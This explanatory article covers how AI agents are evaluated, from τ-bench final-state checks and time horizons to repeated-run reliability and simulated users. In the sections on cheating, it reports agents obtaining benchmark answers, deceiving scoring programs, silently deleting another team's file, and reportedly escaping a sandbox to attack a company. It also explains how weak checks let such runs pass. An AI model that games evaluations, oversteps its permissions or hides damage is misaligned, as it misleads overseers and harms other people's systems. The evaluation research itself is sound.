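In one shop task, the customer is Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is also described in the prompt as in debt, sad and very brief, so the agent has to ask her for some of this information.

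The agent first has to find her order and confirm that it has arrived. The manual allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. The agent then looks up the prices and finds that returning the bottle saves $54.04, while the two exchanges save $41.64. The agent should tell her both figures, get her confirmation and call the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. The tool changes the order's status to "return requested", and she ends the conversation. A program then compares the database with the required one and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64".

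The table shows how this rule would score five possible runs.

| What the agent does | Database matches | Both amounts stated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both amounts, gets a yes, returns the bottle | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Gives both amounts, announces the return, never calls the tool | No | Yes | 0 |
| Gives both amounts, exchanges the bed and chair | No | Yes | 0 |
| Returns the bottle but mentions only $54.04 | Yes | No | 0 |
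| Gives both amounts, returns the bottle without asking first | Yes | Yes | 1 |

A final-state check is best at catching failures like the second run, where anyone who read only the messages, including Mei Davis, would see nothing wrong. The check also catches unwanted changes, because an agent that returned the bottle but also cancelled another order would leave the database in a different state from the expected one.

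In the fifth run, the agent breaks the manual's rule about confirmation and still passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run.

### What the final state leaves out

Looking something up doesn't change a database, so an agent could read another customer's address, or even tell Mei Davis what it is, and still pass. It could also make a harmful change and reverse it before the end, if the tools allow that.

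The search for required figures is also crude. An agent that rounds the first amount to "about 54 dollars" fails, even if the customer is content with that. An agent that gives $41.64 as a delivery fee passes the check for that figure, and one that quotes a refund of $154.04 passes the check for "54.04" because the longer number contains it.

Valid alternative solutions, such as the loophole that Opus 4.5 found in an airline's policy, are harder to handle. A tester can add such a solution to the accepted list, but only after an agent has found it and somebody has read the trajectory. Using only tasks with a single acceptable outcome avoids some of these cases, but tasks that could reasonably end in several ways are common in real customer service.

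A check of the final database can also accept a failed run when the agent should have refused a request. In one airline task, the customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The manual forbids this, so the agent should refuse and offer to cancel and rebook. But if a task permits no change at all, the database should end as it began, and an agent that crashes immediately meets that requirement as well as one that explains the rule.

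Suppose 10 of 50 tasks are like this and require no particular figures in the messages. An agent that does nothing then scores 20%, so another agent's 56% is less impressive than it looks. Rescaling scores so that doing nothing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1 turns the 56% into (56 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.45. A tester can easily measure this baseline by running an agent that never acts.

### Later versions and current scores

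The first successor, τ²-bench, also gave tools to the simulated customer. In its telecom domain, both sides can act, as they would in a technical support call (*MUA-RL*, 2025). An agent might be able to change the customer's account but not the settings on their phone. Whether the run ends in the right state then depends partly on how clearly the agent gives instructions and partly on how well the customer follows them.

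Later versions added spoken conversations and a banking domain, and corrected faulty tasks. *T1-Bench* (2026) keeps the simulated customer but covers more service domains, including tasks that span several. A customer may search, filter, book, modify and cancel within one conversation, so the agent must keep track of what earlier tool calls returned.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) measures efficiency, which a final-state check does not measure. For each of 191 long tasks, people drew a graph of all the evidence an agent might legitimately need. A program matches each recorded tool call to the graph. A call counts as useful if it obtains a piece of evidence or makes a later call possible, and all other calls count as waste. All models use the same tools and scaffold. The method depends on a complete graph, since an agent that took a sensible route the graph's makers hadn't thought of would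 be scored as wasteful.

In the original experiments, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Agents struggled most with complicated database reasoning, unusual rules and customers who wanted several things at once. The top score on Princeton's leaderboard for the airline tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, is 56%. That score is weak evidence of how well the best agents of December 2026 perform, because the leaderboard's models date from 2025 and the team has paused adding new ones.

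Several of its entries are still instructive:

| Model | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort | 56% | $11.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | $42.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | $180.49 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 48% | $23.83 |
| o4-mini, high effort, other scaffold | 18% | $20.57 |

Changing the scaffold lowered o4-mini's score by 38 points, a much larger difference than any between the models in the first four rows. Each entry comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so one task is worth 2 points and the 8-point gap between o4-mini and GPT-5 is a difference of four tasks. The standard error of a 56% score is about 7 points.

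### Faulty tasks and a leaked file

A final-state check is reliable only if the required state is correct. Auditors later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. If all 24 faulty tasks failed agents that did everything right, a faultless agent would pass only the other 26 and score 52%. The top agents on the Princeton leaderboard passed 28 tasks, so if they faced the same tasks, they passed at least two of the faulty ones.

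An error in the required answer can also help an agent. Yao and colleagues often produced the required actions by copying and editing those of a GPT-4 Turbo agent, which was easier than writing them from scratch. Any mistake the annotator overlooked became part of the required answer, and agents that tend to make the same mistake would score higher because of it. Running the tasks repeatedly and inspecting those with low success rates wouldn't reveal such an error, because the task would look easy.

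A different fault invalidated some of Princeton's own results in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. One scaffold in the official τ-bench repository gives the model worked examples before it starts, and those examples included tasks from the test itself. The Princeton team discovered this only when it analysed the logs, after paying for the runs, and it removed all results for that scaffold in December 2025. The database check could not detect the leak, because an agent that has seen the answer leaves the correct final state.

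### What 21,730 logs contained

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard exists partly to find such problems. Its team tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, for about $40,000 in total. One program ran all the tests and recorded every model call and its cost.

The results are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Accuracy was equal or lower at the higher effort setting in 21 of 36 comparisons, so the 21 include ties. Even if none were ties, at least 21 decreases would occur about a fifth of the time if higher effort were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy. The comparisons show that extra reasoning often brought no gain. On the airline tasks, higher effort raised o4-mini's score with one scaffold and lowered it with the other. For Anthropic's models, "high" effort was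 a budget of only 4,096 tokens, so the finding may not apply to models that reason at much greater length.

Spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy either. The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its cost on only one of the nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

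The team then had language models search 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks for certain kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of the findings by hand. In two of the benchmarks, agents violated an explicit instruction in their final answer on more than 60% of failed tasks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. We can't tell from the logs how many of those tasks it would otherwise have passed, but the test environment probably caused some of the failures.

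Some agents received contradictory instructions. One benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Agents that followed the scaffold's instructions sometimes submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which the scoring program counted as wrong.

Agents that tested their own results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Self-checking may well help, but the tasks on which agents can more easily check their work may also be easier to complete.

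The logs also show that failures of different severity can get the same score. A web agent scores zero whether it admits it can't find an answer or leaks the user's credit card details while looking for one. A final-state check would also give the agents that booked flights with the wrong card the same zero as an agent that booked nothing. A company choosing between two agents with the same success rate would want to know which kind of failure each tends to produce.

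### Cheating on tests

In eight runs, the Princeton team found that agents had obtained the benchmark's answers. Researchers have since tried to measure how often agents cheat, using different definitions of cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, counts a run as cheating if the model leaves the permitted scope of the task or does something the rules prohibit. In a review of old test logs, NIST, the US standards agency, includes the use of information that wouldn't be available in the real situation the test imitates. Both teams used language models to read the logs and warn that their detectors may miss cases.

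Reported rates of cheating vary widely between studies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. An earlier study had found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. For one of these benchmarks, NIST had found it in 0.3% of all runs, including failures. The comparable Dreadnode figure is 41.5 − 26.1, or about 15%, which is roughly fifty times NIST's. The models and test conditions also differed, so better detection may not explain the whole gap.

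Dreadnode then told the models not to cheat, first briefly and then with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant failure. The strictest prompt reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. The 1,518 trajectories include one run per model, task and prompt, so each model had only 23 runs under each prompt. Chance could explain some of the four increases, but the overall drop is too large to be due to chance.

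The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the December 2026 launch.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
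| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of neighbouring models in the upper half of the table is uncertain, but the gap between them and the last two models is not in doubt. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

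Its definition covers more than deceiving a scoring program. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report this. A check that measured only the free space would pass this run. To catch the damage, testers have to include in the required state everything that should stay unchanged, which is easy for a small shop database and much harder for a company's computer network.

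*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) claims in its headline quotation that such test results predict conduct elsewhere. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. This research supports the general idea but doesn't link a particular rate in Gray Swan's table to a particular risk.

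In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A final-state check covers only the environment that the testers built, so it could not have detected the attack.

### Time horizons

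Success rates on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 60% on easy tasks may reflect less ability than 30% on hard ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, puts tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two existing collections and on 66 new, shorter tasks.

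To estimate the horizon, one fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes people a time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, the usual form is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability of success is one half. With a horizon of 8 hours and $\beta = 1$, the agent would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. An 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace somebody for a working day, because it would fail about half of 8-hour tasks. The 8 hours is how long the tasks take people, and the agent may finish much sooner.

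In METR's first data, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which roughly agrees with the 3.6-month estimate given that the tasks have changed.

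The curve assumes that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost linearly elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. A steady upward trend in horizons does not necessarily mean a steady rise in ability.

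The human times are another weak point. METR averages the times of successful attempts, which leaves out the people who tried and failed. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours could really be 5 or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the doubling time stays the same. It would change if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

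Estimates are least certain for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to make them fail. When METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, though METR had replaced many of the tasks in between.

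Longer tasks would help, but evaluators must first time people doing them. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the likely cost at more than a million dollars. Human completion time is also a poor measure when the people timed are worse at the task than the model, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

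METR has also added tasks that depend on judgement, where models do less well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. The task had no required state to compare the results with, so METR's researchers read and scored the designs themselves, and considered none of them useful.

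## Repeated and disturbed runs: how steadily agents behave

An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time, partly because models generate text with some randomness and simulated customers phrase things differently in each run. An average success rate doesn't distinguish tasks the agent always passes from tasks it passes only sometimes, so testers run every task several times. Some also disturb the runs by rewording requests or making tools fail.

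### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If a tester has run a task $n$ times and $c$ of the runs succeeded, the standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

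The tester then averages them over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. Pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because the agent failed only twice and any four runs include a success. But if the agent's true success rate is 0.75, four attempts will all fail about 0.4% of the time.

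Estimating pass^4 by raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, here $0.75^4$ or 0.32, gives a figure that is too high on average. Suppose an agent passes a task exactly half the time, so its true pass^2 is 0.25. Two runs will give two successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and none a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate in each case gives 1, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.375 when weighted by these probabilities.

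Pass@k suits work where someone can easily check each result and discard the failures, such as code with a good set of tests, while pass^k suits a job that has to work every time, such as a monthly payroll. A company that handles many different requests once each should look first at pass^1, since an agent with a pass^1 of 0.95 will fail about 50 of 1,000 customers however steady it is.

The other two numbers help show whether the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An agent that always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^4 and a pass@4 of 0.5, while one that has a 50% chance of passing each task on any run has a pass^4 of 0.06 and a pass@4 of 0.94.

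### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench has 507 tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each task 20 times with each of 18 models. As in τ-bench, a simulated user answers the agent's questions and a program checks the final records. For 30 tasks, a model judge also checks the agent's last message.

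Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent passes only if the booking contains the request, the support ticket shows the right resolution, and the agent has told the guest that the room is subject to availability.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
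|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 tasks (75%), and Kimi-K3 on 99 (20%). A company whose requests resembled these tasks could find out which ones GPT-6 Astra fails and give those to its staff. With Kimi-K3, the staff would have to check nearly everything. Kimi-K3 would be the better choice if checking were easy, because it passed 476 tasks at least once.

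Checking is unlikely to be easy here. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally, so the run looked complete. Pass@20 is also measured with a clean database for every attempt. In a real shop, a second attempt would start with any changes the first had made, such as a refund on the wrong order.

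Passing all 20 runs is a strict test, but it doesn't prove that an agent is dependable. An agent with a true success rate of 86% on a task would pass all 20 runs about 5% of the time. The test can also penalise agents for faults that aren't theirs, because Li and colleagues count server errors as failures. If such an error spoiled one run in 200, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only about 90% of tasks.

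The simulated users also make mistakes. Two language models reviewed 19,390 of the simulated users' replies and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flags and confirmed about half.

The paper's published pass^20 figures are harder to compare than the counts in the table. For most models, Li and colleagues used the shortcut of raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which overestimates pass^20. They chose it because the standard estimate is zero for any task with a failure, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. GPT-5.4 has a published pass^20 of 30.6%, although it passed all 20 runs on only 25.2% of tasks. Claude Opus 5's published 47.5% matches its direct count, so its lead is larger than the published figures suggest.

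### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat steadiness over repeated runs as one part of reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and devised twelve measures for them. Each measure is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

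| Dimension | Measure | What testers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in runs of the same task |
| | Action types | How often each kind of action occurs in different runs |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions in different runs |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls in different runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without failing tools |
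| | Environment | Accuracy with altered and original data formats |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded and original requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successful and in failed runs |
| | Brier score | Confidence and result, by squared difference |
| Safety | Compliance | Runs with and without a broken rule |
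| | Harm | Severity of the violations that occur |

If $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

A task the agent solves 80% of the time scores $(1.6 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. A task it solves half the time scores 0, and a task it always or never solves scores 1. The preprint used a different formula, which gave zero to every task with mixed results. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team publishes its scores, four readers pointed out the mistake. With only a few runs, the corrected measure still overstates the consistency of unsteady agents. Over five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

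The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. Their combined safety score has the same weakness, since it multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity. An agent that does the most severe kind of harm in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a minor rule in 4% of runs. Looking at compliance and harm separately shows the difference between the two agents.

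### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose 165 questions require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The second was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors.

They ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Even then results vary, because of rounding differences and changes in server load, for instance. They also ran the tasks under three kinds of disturbance:

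- **Rewording.** GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Faults.** A program made 20% of calls go wrong, for example with timeouts, server errors or rate limits.
- **Altered formats.** Tools returned the same data in a different form. "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

The robustness score is the accuracy under disturbance divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. After each task, the agent also rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the trajectories for broken rules.

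Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

Consistency was weak throughout, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. The result may also be partly due to the measure itself, since an agent that fails every time scores as consistent. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and the most accurate solves 80.0%, but their outcome consistency scores are close, at 0.80 and 0.85.

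The team also found that agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but varied their order. Some of the gap between the two scores comes from the formulas used to calculate them. Suppose an agent looks up a flight twice and books once in one run, then looks up once and books twice in another. The runs differ by one action out of three. The measure of action order gives 0.67, but the measure of action types gives 0.92, because small differences barely lower its score.

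**Predictability** improved in part. Newer models, especially Claude models, stated a confidence closer to their actual success rate. Their discrimination, or ability to tell which tasks they had failed, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. If a model's stated confidence matches its success rate but its discrimination is poor, a user knows roughly how often it fails but not which answers to check.

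Calibration also improves partly because accuracy does. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a calibration score and a Brier score equal to its success rate, so both rise as it solves more tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 airline tasks lists an agent with 50.0% accuracy and a calibration score of 0.52, barely above the 0.50 it would get by always reporting 100% confidence. The top agent has 83.1% accuracy and a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for always reporting 100%, so its stated confidence partly reflects how often it fails.

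Safety also improved. The newest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common were wrong charges and refunds.

Agents are much more robust to faults than to rewording. On Princeton's tracker, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 under faults, but only two do so with reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Their explanation is that an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different web search and drift further from the answer with every step.

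The fault test was milder than a 20% fault rate would imply. In the paper's pseudocode, the program retries a failed call up to three times before it reports an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so a fault reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. The scores may therefore be high mainly because the agents rarely met a fault.

The rewording test also has a flaw, in that some rewordings change how hard the task is. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording that the paper presents as equivalent asks for the population of Paris, which leaves the agent much less to work out. Other rewordings may have made tasks harder by dropping a detail, so some of the measured sensitivity could reflect changes in the task.

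Removing the 24 faulty airline tasks raised every agent's accuracy. Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's o1 lists its accuracy as 49.6% on all 50 tasks and 72.3% on the 26 sound ones, which implies that it passed about a quarter of its runs on the faulty tasks. Its predictability rose from 0.64 to 0.75, while its robustness barely changed (0.94 to 0.93). Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. A wrong answer key can make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

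### Objections and replies

Rabanser and colleagues accept several criticisms. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and with only 26 airline tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. They used only one scaffold per benchmark, although scaffolds can change a model's results greatly, and they plan to test scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. They also acknowledge that a temperature of zero may make agents look steadier than they would be in use.

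The choice and weighting of the measures are partly subjective. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they took the dimensions from established engineering fields and fixed the list of measures before running any experiments, so that their expectations about the results couldn't influence the choice. This is a good defence against the charge that they picked measures to suit their conclusion, but it doesn't show that equal weights are right. They invite users to choose their own weights.

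Variation can also be harmless or useful. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that reaches the right result by a different route may have done nothing wrong. Users can drop any measure that doesn't fit their purpose, but the published overall score includes the measures of action type and order by default, so an agent loses points if it sometimes finds a shorter route. For customer service, outcome consistency is probably the more useful measure, unless auditors need the agent to follow a fixed procedure.

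Rabanser and colleagues argue that high accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They are answering a more fundamental objection, that reliability will improve on its own as models do, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. The ThinkingBox results support their argument. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 (58.3% against 65.4%), yet it got the same result in all 20 runs on 75% of tasks, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4.

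The same comparison suggests that consistency can improve quickly from one generation to the next, at least on this kind of task. Rabanser and colleagues' data end in May 2026 and don't include GPT-6 Astra. They concede in their post that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress may not be slow in absolute terms, and that a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. For high-stakes unsupervised work, they would keep worrying about how the remaining failures occur until accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%.

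Reliability engineers usually ask for something more specific than a score. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means little unless it defines failure, specifies the operating conditions and gives evidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree with the aim but consider it premature for agents, because agents may encounter any web page or request and nobody has yet classified their failures well. They compare the situation to early software engineering, when people counted defects long before they had a theory of them.

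Evidence of this kind also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues say that after any change to the model, prompt or tools, whatever the change affects should be tested again. Repeating all of ThinkingBox after an update would take 10,140 runs.

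## Real people in place of simulated users

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations between people and language models for *SimulatorArena*, or about $11 each. At that price, repeating the ThinkingBox tests with human customers would cost more than $110,000 per model. People also change from one round to the next, so nobody can repeat such a test exactly. Simulated users are cheap and can be given the same instructions for every agent.

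Simulated users produce the customer's side of the conversation, and in some tests they also rate the agent afterwards. τ-bench uses them only for the conversation.

### 451 people in the customer's role

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, examined both jobs by running τ-bench with 451 people playing the customer. They used 165 tasks from the online shop and the airline, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups each covered every task once, giving 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

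The participants were adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each read a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with the agent as the customer until the task seemed finished. A survey then asked whether the agent had succeeded. The possible answers were "exceeded expectations", yes, partially, no because the task failed, and no because of a policy that the agent clearly explained. Other questions covered efficiency, the agent's clarifying questions, how human and smooth the conversation felt, overall performance, and whether the participant would use the agent again.

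GPT-5 screened the conversations for careless role-playing. One of the researchers had labelled 51 of them by hand and judged 40 to be sound, but GPT-5 rejected 6 of those 40. If it tended to reject the more difficult customers, the remaining conversations are a little easier for the agent than conversations with people in general.

### How the User-Sim Index works

The User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: style, the amount of information given, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each combines several simple measurements, such as the share of turns that contain a polite word. If the simulator's value is $M$ and the human value is $H$, the score for that measurement is

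$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with a simulator to its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent succeeded across all the simulators. They calculated the gap between the two rates at each level, then averaged the gaps, each weighted by the number of tasks at that level. An average gap of 12 percentage points gives a score of 88. The sixth score compares the simulator's survey answers with those of the participants.

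| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Errors | Outcomes | Survey | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
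| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

The first row shows how well the groups of people matched each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, but its style was still far from human. Models with greater general ability weren't reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 is much stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo but has a lower index.

The people's survey score of 97.4 is surprisingly high, since it implies that different people gave almost identical answers. In *SimulatorArena*, when two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 78.5% of the pairs gave the interaction different ratings on a ten-point scale. Even if the people's survey score were only 78.3, the best any simulator achieved, their index would still be 89.5.

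A tester who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds should look at the outcome column. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human success rates as closely as one group of people matched another, but it ranks 28th of 31 on the index. Much of the index concerns wording, and some of that, such as how often the customer uses a dash, probably makes little difference to an agent.

### Easier customers

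Some differences in behaviour probably do affect the agent. This is how GPT-4o compared with people:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| With a polite word or phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one shop task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave further details only when asked. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered the question in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It needed three turns, compared with the participant's eight.

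In an airline task, the agent had the wrong booking. The human participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the booking, even though the agent had just said it was for a different trip.

These examples are clearer evidence of how people react to errors than the statistics are, because Zhou and colleagues counted certain words and phrases in all of the customer's turns without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

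The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. The 14-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, as the standard error of the human figure is about 2 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode". The agent succeeded less often with the four models specially trained to imitate users or people than with the human participants, which the researchers attribute to trouble following complex instructions.

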